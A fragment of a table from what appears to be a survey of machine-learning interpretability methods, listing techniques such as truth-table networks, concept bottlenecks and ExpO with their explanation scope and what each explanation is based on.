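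| Regional tree regularisation | Semi-local | Active | Queries |
| Truth-table network | Global | Active | Weights |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Semi-local | Active | Weights and hidden units |
| Prototype layer | Global, with a local explanation for each input | Active | Prototypes and similarity scores |
| Concept bottleneck | Local for the concept values, global for the step to the label | Active | Concept values and the weights that follow them |
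| ExpO | Local | Active | Queries, if LIME supplies the attributions |
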